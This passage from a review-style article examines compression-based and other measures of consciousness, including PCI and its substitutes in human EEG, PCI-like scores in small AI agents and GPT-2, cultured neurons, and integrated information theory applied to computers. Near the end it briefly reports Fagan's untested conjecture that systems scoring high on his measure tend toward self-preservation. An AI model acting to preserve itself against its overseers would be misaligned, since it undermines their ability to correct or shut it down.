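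Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity behaved differently in the model. It rose sharply at the intermediate setting and stayed high when the influence grew stronger, although the response to a pulse became simple again. A measure that could replace PCI would have to fall on both sides, and the researchers found that fluidity did. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into short windows.
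2. In each window, measure how strongly every pair of channels is correlated.
3. Compare the resulting pattern of correlations with the pattern in every other window.
4. Take the variance of these comparisons.

Fluidity is low if the pattern never changes, because all the comparisons are then alike. It is also low if every window has a new, unrelated pattern. It is high when the brain stays in one pattern for a while, switches to another and later returns.

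In the 15 volunteers, fluidity, like PCI, perfectly separated recordings with reported experience from those without. Another measure, the number of distinct patterns of activity across the electrodes, was lower under anaesthesia in every volunteer, including the five who dreamed on ketamine. It therefore tracked anaesthesia or unresponsiveness rather than reported experience.

The model only loosely matches the real experiment. The researchers compressed ten seconds of simulated activity after each pulse, while real responses last a few hundred milliseconds, and they used the same connections between regions for everyone. It is also not very surprising that one of several measures separated the groups perfectly, since there were only 30 recordings.

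#### Distance from equilibrium

*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) uses the fluctuation-dissipation theorem from physics. According to this theorem, the spontaneous fluctuations of a system at equilibrium can be used to predict how it will respond to a small push. For example, the more a bead on a spring jiggles in still water at a given temperature, the softer the spring is and the further a push will move the bead. If someone stirs the water, the bead jiggles more although the spring is the same, so the prediction is wrong. The size of the error indicates how far the system is from equilibrium.

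The researchers fitted a linear model with random noise to spontaneous brain activity. They used it to calculate how each brain would respond to a small disturbance, then compared the result with the response that equilibrium would predict. No real pulse was necessary for this measure, but all the participants had also undergone real stimulation, so the researchers could compare the error with PCI:

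| Group | Number | Correlation with PCI | Correlation when predicting new individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice under three levels of anaesthesia | 8 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Healthy people, awake and anaesthetised | 15 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Patients with disorders of consciousness | 17 | 0.62 | 0.46 (p = 0.06) |

The correlations in mice and healthy people remained significant after the researchers controlled for the level or type of anaesthesia, which suggests they don't arise simply because anaesthesia lowers both measures. In the patients, the researchers calculated the new measure without knowing anyone's PCI or diagnosis, which reduces the risk that they adjusted the method to fit. A correlation of 0.62 leaves more than 60 per cent of the variation in PCI unexplained, and the new measure predicted PCI least well in the group for which doctors most need a substitute.

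PCI separated responsive from unresponsive patients without error, and the new measure did so almost perfectly. The new measure had a higher correlation with behavioural scores, at 0.71 compared with 0.56 for PCI. This may not be an advantage, because doctors want a measure that can detect awareness in patients who cannot show it, and the results of such a measure should sometimes differ from behavioural scores.

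The healthy volunteers probably came from the same experiment that Breyton and colleagues analysed, since the drugs and numbers match. Breyton and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the slope of the power spectrum correlated with PCI in their data. At least three measures of spontaneous activity, including this simple slope, track PCI in what may be the same 15 people. In the mice, the distance from equilibrium also rose with the frequency of the slow waves. New recordings in which the spectrum and PCI give conflicting results, such as those from minimally conscious patients with strong delta waves, would better test whether the newer measures add information beyond the spectrum.

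The studies are also not fully independent because Marcello Massimini, who helped design PCI, is an author of both. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues disclose that he co-founded a university spin-off company and is named on a patent application for assessing consciousness.

Neither PCI nor its substitute, the distance from equilibrium, worked well in nine further patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. PCI was at its lowest possible level in all the unresponsive patients, so it could not distinguish between them. The distance from equilibrium varied but did not differ significantly between diagnoses. Many of these patients had very weak EEG signals, which make the model hard to fit and leave few significant responses for PCI to compress.

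## Compression scores in artificial networks and cultured neurons

Researchers can run the same compressor on an artificial network's activity as on an EEG. Treating the result as evidence about consciousness assumes that a score calibrated on humans keeps its meaning in a system with a different architecture, time scale and source of noise. Casarotto and colleagues set the PCI cut-off of 0.31 using people who could say whether they had been conscious. No comparable group of machines exists, because a language model trained on human text can describe experiences whether or not it has any. Researchers can therefore test this assumption only indirectly, by checking whether the score behaves in other systems as a theory predicts.

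### What researchers have to choose again

A study of a new kind of system needs new answers to at least five questions that EEG researchers have settled by convention:

| Choice | Human brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Electrodes or estimated cortical sources | Network units, memory slots, layers or physical parts of a chip |
| Time step | A few milliseconds | One move in a game, one token or one layer |
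| Precision | Usually 0 or 1 after a threshold | 4-byte floats, 2-byte floats or binary symbols |
| Perturbation | A magnetic pulse | Any change to any unit, of any size |
| Baseline | Activity before the pulse | The same run without the perturbation |

PCI's significance test uses the brain's ordinary fluctuations as a baseline. Most artificial networks lack this baseline because they add no noise of their own. Given the same input and starting state, they produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If a researcher runs such a network once with a pulse and once without, the pulse caused any difference beyond rounding, however small. If each of these differences becomes a 1, a pulse that spreads faintly to every unit fills the matrix with ones. The source entropy is then zero and PCI is undefined.

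Setting a minimum size by hand avoids this, but the minimum determines how far the response seems to spread. If a pulse changes the first layer by 1 unit and its effect shrinks tenfold from each layer to the next, a minimum of 0.05 gives a response in two layers, and 0.0005 gives a response in four.

In a language model, the irregularity often comes from outside the network. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a random number generator picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Raising the temperature would probably make the activations harder to compress, even though the network itself would not change.

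Tokens are also a different kind of time step from milliseconds. Sampling an EEG faster lowers its score, but a language model has one set of activations per token and none between tokens to sample. The model could score higher than an EEG for this reason alone.

Numerical format can change a zlib score even when the network does the same computation. As 4-byte floats, 0.7 and 0.7001 share too few bytes for zlib to match them. In bfloat16, a 2-byte format common in machine learning, both become the bytes 63 and 51. A unit that drifts slowly between these values therefore gives zlib irregular data in the first format and constant data in the second. Converting the original 4-byte numbers to an 8-byte format adds only zeros. An ideal compressor's output would stay the same size while the raw size doubled, so the compressed fraction would halve.

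A large network's activations for a single token can also exceed zlib's window. GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019, has 24 processing blocks that each output 1,024 numbers per token. Stored as 4-byte floats, the outputs for one token take up 98,304 bytes, three times the window. If a researcher flattens the recording one token at a time, zlib can't match any token's activations to those of the token before. Storing each activation as a single bit would fit about ten tokens in the window.

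### Phua's agents

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) provides the clearest test of a PCI-like score in artificial agents. Phua built small agents with components from several theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a central, limited-capacity store broadcasts it to the rest of the system. The agents moved around a simple grid for up to 32 steps. Early on they saw two cues, a colour and a type of object, which they had to report later. Phua trained them to imitate a program that always took the right action.

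There were four main designs:

- A0 is a feedforward network with no memory.
- A1 has a recurrent layer of 64 units, which carries information from one step to the next.
- B1 adds a workspace of four memory slots with 16 numbers each, and chooses its actions from the contents of all the slots.
- B2 adds a self-model, which monitors the workspace and estimates whether the agent's answer will be correct.

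To compute PCI-A, a PCI-like score, Phua injects a pulse of noise into the workspace, records the workspace states that follow, binarises them, and compresses the result with a gzip-style Lempel-Ziv algorithm. He describes the score as the size of the compressed file. The published values are below 1, so he must have normalised them, but he doesn't state how. A0 and A1 have no workspace, and he doesn't explain which part of them he perturbed and recorded.

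| Agent | PCI-A, average of 20 trained copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A0, feedforward | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| A1, recurrent | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| B1, workspace | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The workspace agent's average PCI-A score was less than half that of either baseline. If PCI-A measured integration, this agent should have scored highest, because its actions depend on a store that combines information from different moments. The feedforward agent had the highest average, although it has no integrated information according to integrated information theory (IIT). All three averages are above the human cut-off of 0.31, so applying it would classify every agent as conscious, including the one with no memory.

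#### Why the workspace lowered the score

Phua offers three explanations, which could all be true. A shared workspace sends the same signal to many units, so their activity becomes redundant. The bottleneck may also pull the network back towards a few stable patterns, so that a disturbance fades instead of branching out. Finally, the baselines may score high because they fail in a disorganised way, producing irregular activity that a compressor cannot shorten.

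An earlier experiment with the same task supports the third explanation. Cues reached the agents only through the workspace, so A0 and A1 had to guess. They chose the right action in about 16 and 15 per cent of steps, compared with 91 per cent for B1. If the PCI-A comparison used the same wiring, it compared one agent that could do the task with two that could not. A fairer test would give the baselines direct access to the cues.

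The workspace's role as a memory could also explain the result. A slot keeps its contents until the agent overwrites it, and Phua notes that the agents wrote cues only occasionally. Suppose the workspace starts empty and changes twice in 32 steps. Its 64 values, packed as single bits, take up 256 bytes over the episode, but the workspace has only three distinct states. Gzip could reduce the data to roughly 45 bytes, including 18 for its header and checksum. A memory that works well would then score low because its contents rarely change.

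A0's high score needs a different explanation, because a network without memory can't carry a pulse forward to the next step. It can affect later activity only if the pulse makes the agent move differently, which changes what the agent sees. So, unlike in a brain, the activity Phua recorded after the first step was not an echo of the pulse inside the network.

#### Correct minus incorrect trials

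Phua also calculated ΔPCI, the average PCI-A on correct trials minus the average on incorrect ones. If failure inflates complexity, comparing an agent with itself should remove some of the distortion. He describes this as a practical control, not a prediction of IIT.

ΔPCI added little to Phua's predictions of how much accuracy each agent lost when the task differed from its training. A measure of how widely the workspace slots shared information explained about 15 per cent of the variation in these losses, and adding ΔPCI raised this to about 17 per cent. Higher ΔPCI values went with larger losses, so they were a sign of fragility. ΔPCI also depends on having enough failures to subtract, and B1 made no errors reporting the cues when there was no noise.

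The size of the pulse probably matters as well. Workspace noise at 4 per cent of the normal signal cut B1's accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, while B2's stayed above 80 per cent with noise at 50 per cent. The same pulse could therefore disturb one agent much more than another. Phua does not report the strength of the PCI-A pulse or a PCI-A value for B2.

#### How far the result extends

Each average covers 20 copies of an agent, trained from different random starting points, or seeds. Phua warns that a sample of this size can reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The difference between A1 and B1 is more than 20 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But all the copies of an agent share the same design, simple task and training method, so adding seeds would make the averages more precise without showing whether other workspaces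 also lower the score.

Phua states that none of the agents is conscious and that they are only working models of the theories. If he is right, the experiment can't show whether PCI-A separates conscious systems from unconscious ones, because it included no conscious systems. It does show that the score can fall when a designer adds a component meant to integrate information. Phua treats that result as a warning about transferring PCI to machines, not as a refutation of PCI in humans or of IIT.

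### Temporal correlation and metastability in GPT-2

An index can also be designed to give noise a low score. Ugail and Howard (2026) tried this with GPT-2-medium in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They recorded 128 units from four of the model's 24 blocks while it generated 256 tokens at a time. Their index combines two properties of these recordings and does not use compression.

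The first is the Hurst exponent H, which measures how long fluctuations persist. Uncorrelated noise has an H of 0.5, and higher values mean that a unit above its average tends to stay above it. Ugail and Howard convert H into a score that peaks at 0.7:

score = exp[−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²)].

The second property is metastability, or how much the units' synchrony varies over time. The researchers filter each unit's activity to keep rhythms that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens. At each token t they calculate

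R(t) = |average of exp(iθ) over all units|,

where θ is a unit's position in its cycle. R is 1 if all the units are in step and near 0 if they are spread evenly around the cycle. Metastability is the standard deviation of R(t). The index is the average of the two scores after each has been standardised across all 75 recordings, so an index of 0 is average for this experiment.

| Condition | H | Metastability | Index |
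|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning, noise added to weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning, attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| Reasoning prompts, high temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.19 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.58 |

Noisy, high-temperature sampling scored below structured reasoning on Ugail and Howard's index (p < 0.001 after correction). The noisy condition might well have had the highest Lempel-Ziv score, but they did not compress their recordings. They claim that their index characterises activity more richly than Lempel-Ziv complexity does. Compressing the same 75 matrices would be an easy way to test that claim.

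The statistics are also hard to reconcile. Repetition had a lower average than noisy sampling, yet its difference from reasoning was not significant after correction. The published standard errors imply a t-value of about 8 for that comparison, but the reported value is 2.48, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

#### The target of 0.7

Ugail and Howard set the target of 0.7 by hand, based on values of 0.6 to 0.8 reported for EEG in wakefulness. They acknowledge that they had no principled way to calibrate it for a language model. The choice affects the ranking because reasoning and repetition are almost equally far from 0.7, on opposite sides. For the averages in the table, the formula gives 0.99 for reasoning and 0.98 for repetition. With a target of 0.6, still within the EEG range, reasoning would drop to 0.72 and repetition to 0.89, so the first half of the index would rank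 repetition higher.

Using waking EEG as the target also assumes part of what the comparison should test. The model scores high for resembling a waking brain, but there is no evidence that a correlation across 32 tokens has the same function as one across a few seconds of brain activity.

Another limitation is that, in the damaged models, Ugail and Howard altered blocks 20 to 23 but recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Within one token, information passes only from earlier blocks to later ones, so the damage could affect the recorded activity only by changing the text that the model wrote and then read back. An intact model reading the same text would have had the same activations in those blocks. Ugail and Howard accept that these effects are indirect and that their conditions also differ in vocabulary and predictability. They state that the index describes formal properties of the activity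 and does not imply subjective experience.

### The Attribution Consciousness Index

The Attribution Consciousness Index makes a much bolder claim. Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the brain*, propose it as a measure of a system's potential for consciousness, including in robots. The index does not use compression. It averages the activity of selected regions into one signal R(t), then divides the total size of the signal's changes by the total size of the changes in its slope:

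index = ∫|R′(t)| dt / ∫|R″(t)| dt.

For a sine wave of frequency f, the index equals 1/(2πf), so a 1 Hz wave scores ten times as high as a 10 Hz wave. Slow waves dominate the EEG in deep sleep, so the index could easily rank deep sleep above wakefulness. Lempel-Ziv complexity usually gives the opposite ranking.

The researchers then divide the index by the range of the signal to correct for its size. But the original ratio doesn't depend on the signal's size, so this step makes the result depend on it. They convert the result x into a probability, x/(x + 1), and treat values above 10 as a probability of more than 90 per cent that consciousness will emerge. If a signal measured in volts has a value of 10, expressing the same signal in millivolts lowers the value to 0.01 and the probability to about 1 per cent.

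Escolà-Gascón and colleagues report that values from an artificial network explained 38.4 per cent of the variance in human values. The human values came from 500 simulations of a 76-region brain model, not from recordings of people known to be conscious or unconscious, so agreement between the two sets of values can't validate the threshold.

### Cultured neurons

Neuron cultures have the cells and biological noise of a brain, but not its architecture. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, researchers separated neurons from the cortex of rat embryos and grew them for five to seven weeks on arrays of 60 electrodes. The neurons formed new, largely random connections and fired in synchronised bursts, somewhat like the slow waves of sleep.

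The researchers used carbachol to imitate the chemical signals that keep the brain awake. The drug weakened the slow waves and broke up the bursts in all nine cultures. They assessed spontaneous activity with a version of neural complexity, which measures shared information without compression. Neural complexity rose by about 130 per cent on average, and the increase was significant in six cultures.

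This increase is difficult to interpret because the neurons became less synchronised at the same time. The researchers suggest that individual neurons were more excitable, which made the activity noisier without making the interactions more complex. The measure may also have contributed, because a culture that is mostly silent between bursts has little entropy for its parts to share. More continuous firing can therefore raise the shared information even when synchrony falls.

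In the cultures, PCI rose by an average of 22 per cent even with the outlier included, compared with about 80 per cent in slices of cortex that keep their original circuits and about 100 per cent in humans going from non-REM sleep to wakefulness. In slices and whole brains, after an activating drug or waking up, each pulse is followed by a series of complex waves. In the cultures, the response became smaller but kept much the same shape. The researchers conclude that a chemical signal for wakefulness may not be enough without strong local connections and feedback loops.

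#### What the scores can be compared with

A culture can't report whether it was conscious, so the researchers validate its PCI against physiology instead. Carbachol reduced slow waves and synchrony, and they can compare the direction and size of the change in PCI with changes in slices, animals and people. This tests whether PCI responds to a transition that resembles waking up, but not whether either state involves experience.

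They say their absolute values can't be compared with human ones because the techniques and scales differ. Their matrix contained spikes from 60 electrodes in 5-millisecond bins, whereas Casali and colleagues used estimated currents across the human cortex. Their published formula also uses a natural logarithm instead of the usual base-2 logarithm. If they calculated PCI that way, their values are about 31 per cent lower than the usual formula would give. One culture's score of 0.22 before the drug would then be 0.32 under the usual formula, just above the human cut-off.

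A smaller increase in cultures fits the idea that PCI depends on architecture, but cultures, slices and human brains also differ in size, recording method and what counted as the activated state. The researchers propose growing cultures with designed connections and feedback loops. If PCI rose more in these cultures than in ordinary ones, with the same cells, drug and electrodes, architecture would be a much stronger explanation.

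### Integrated information in a computer

Integrated information theory predicts that no measure of a machine's activity can settle whether it is conscious. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues support this by comparing a network of four binary units with a simple 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer takes eight updates to calculate each of the network's steps, but both go through the same sequence of states.

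The four units of the original network form a single integrated whole. The computer simulating it has no integrated information as a whole, and it breaks up into 24 smaller groups that each have little integrated information. Programming the computer to simulate a different network changes its function but hardly changes this structure. The researchers also find no match with the original network when they treat groups of the computer's components as single units.

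If a researcher records only the four original units and the four memory registers that represent them, the two activity matrices are identical, just as the lamps that replay a brain recording produce the same matrix as the brain. Stimulation would distinguish the lamps from the brain, but it would not distinguish the registers from the original units, because when a researcher flips one register, the computer calculates the same consequences that flipping the corresponding unit would have had. A version of PCI restricted to those registers would therefore give the same score. Recording all 117 of the computer's units would give a different matrix, but the compression method doesn't determine which units a researcher should record.

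Marshall and colleagues nevertheless regard PCI as a successful test of their theory in humans and as one of the most accurate clinical markers of consciousness. The two positions are compatible because a brain's varied response to a pulse usually comes from physically connected neurons, so it is evidence of the causal structure that matters in the theory. A simulation can produce the same response using a processor that reads and writes one value after another.

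Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, apply the same distinction to large language models. In the algorithm, each token's representation can depend on many others, but the chip moves data between memory and processing units on a fixed schedule, and the transistors that compute one part of the model do not continuously influence those that compute another. Under theories like IIT, consciousness depends on the hardware, so a matrix of network activations, which describes the algorithm, records the wrong system.

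This argument assumes that physical causal structure determines consciousness. Computational functionalists hold that the right computation is enough, in which case the simulated network and the original would be equally conscious or unconscious. Chandaria and colleagues show how much such assumptions affect estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious. Their illustrative estimates range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories a person favours and how they interpret the evidence. They warn against treating this as a measured range of probabilities.

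Even IIT allows for conscious machines. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers and propose studying neuromorphic chips, whose components influence one another more like neurons. IIT's calculations will be harder for these chips because they lack the bottlenecks that make conventional computers easy to analyse.

### Compact mechanisms and lookup tables

Another proposal concerns how a system produces its behaviour rather than how its hardware is wired. Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, compares a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every possible input, with a compact program that works the answers out. He defines "operational consciousness" as

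κ = information in successful outputs / information the system has to store.

For example, a complete addition table for the numbers from 0 to 999 covers a million pairs and uses four digits for each sum, so it stores 4 million digits. After answering 1,000 questions, it has produced 4,000 digits and its κ is 0.001. A program that takes up as much space as 1,000 digits gives the same answers with a κ of 4. If the numbers go up to 999,999, the table's κ after 1,000 questions falls to one in a billion, while the same program's κ rises to 7 because the answers are longer.

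This measure gives a higher score for a compressed mechanism, not for incompressible activity. It is similar to Ruffini's theory, which links structured experience to compact models of the world. The two addition systems produce identical outputs, so compressing those outputs can't distinguish them. Their internal activity might differ, but a high Lempel-Ziv score would not show which one had the compact program.

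The examples also suggest that κ measures efficiency more than consciousness. A pocket calculator can score well because addition takes little machinery. Any system's score also rises the longer it runs, so scores can be compared only over the same period. Measuring κ in a real network would require finding the length of the shortest adequate description, which no algorithm can do in general. Fagan presents the idea in a simplified symbolic setting and makes no measurements. His interest in safety comes from a conjecture that systems with a high κ tend to preserve themselves, which the examples do not test.

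IIT and Fagan's measure can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. A compact program on a conventional computer has a high κ, but according to Marshall and colleagues' analysis, the computer as a whole has no integrated information. An activity matrix isn't enough to check either result, because it doesn't contain the program's length, which the first requires, or the hardware's wiring, which the second requires.
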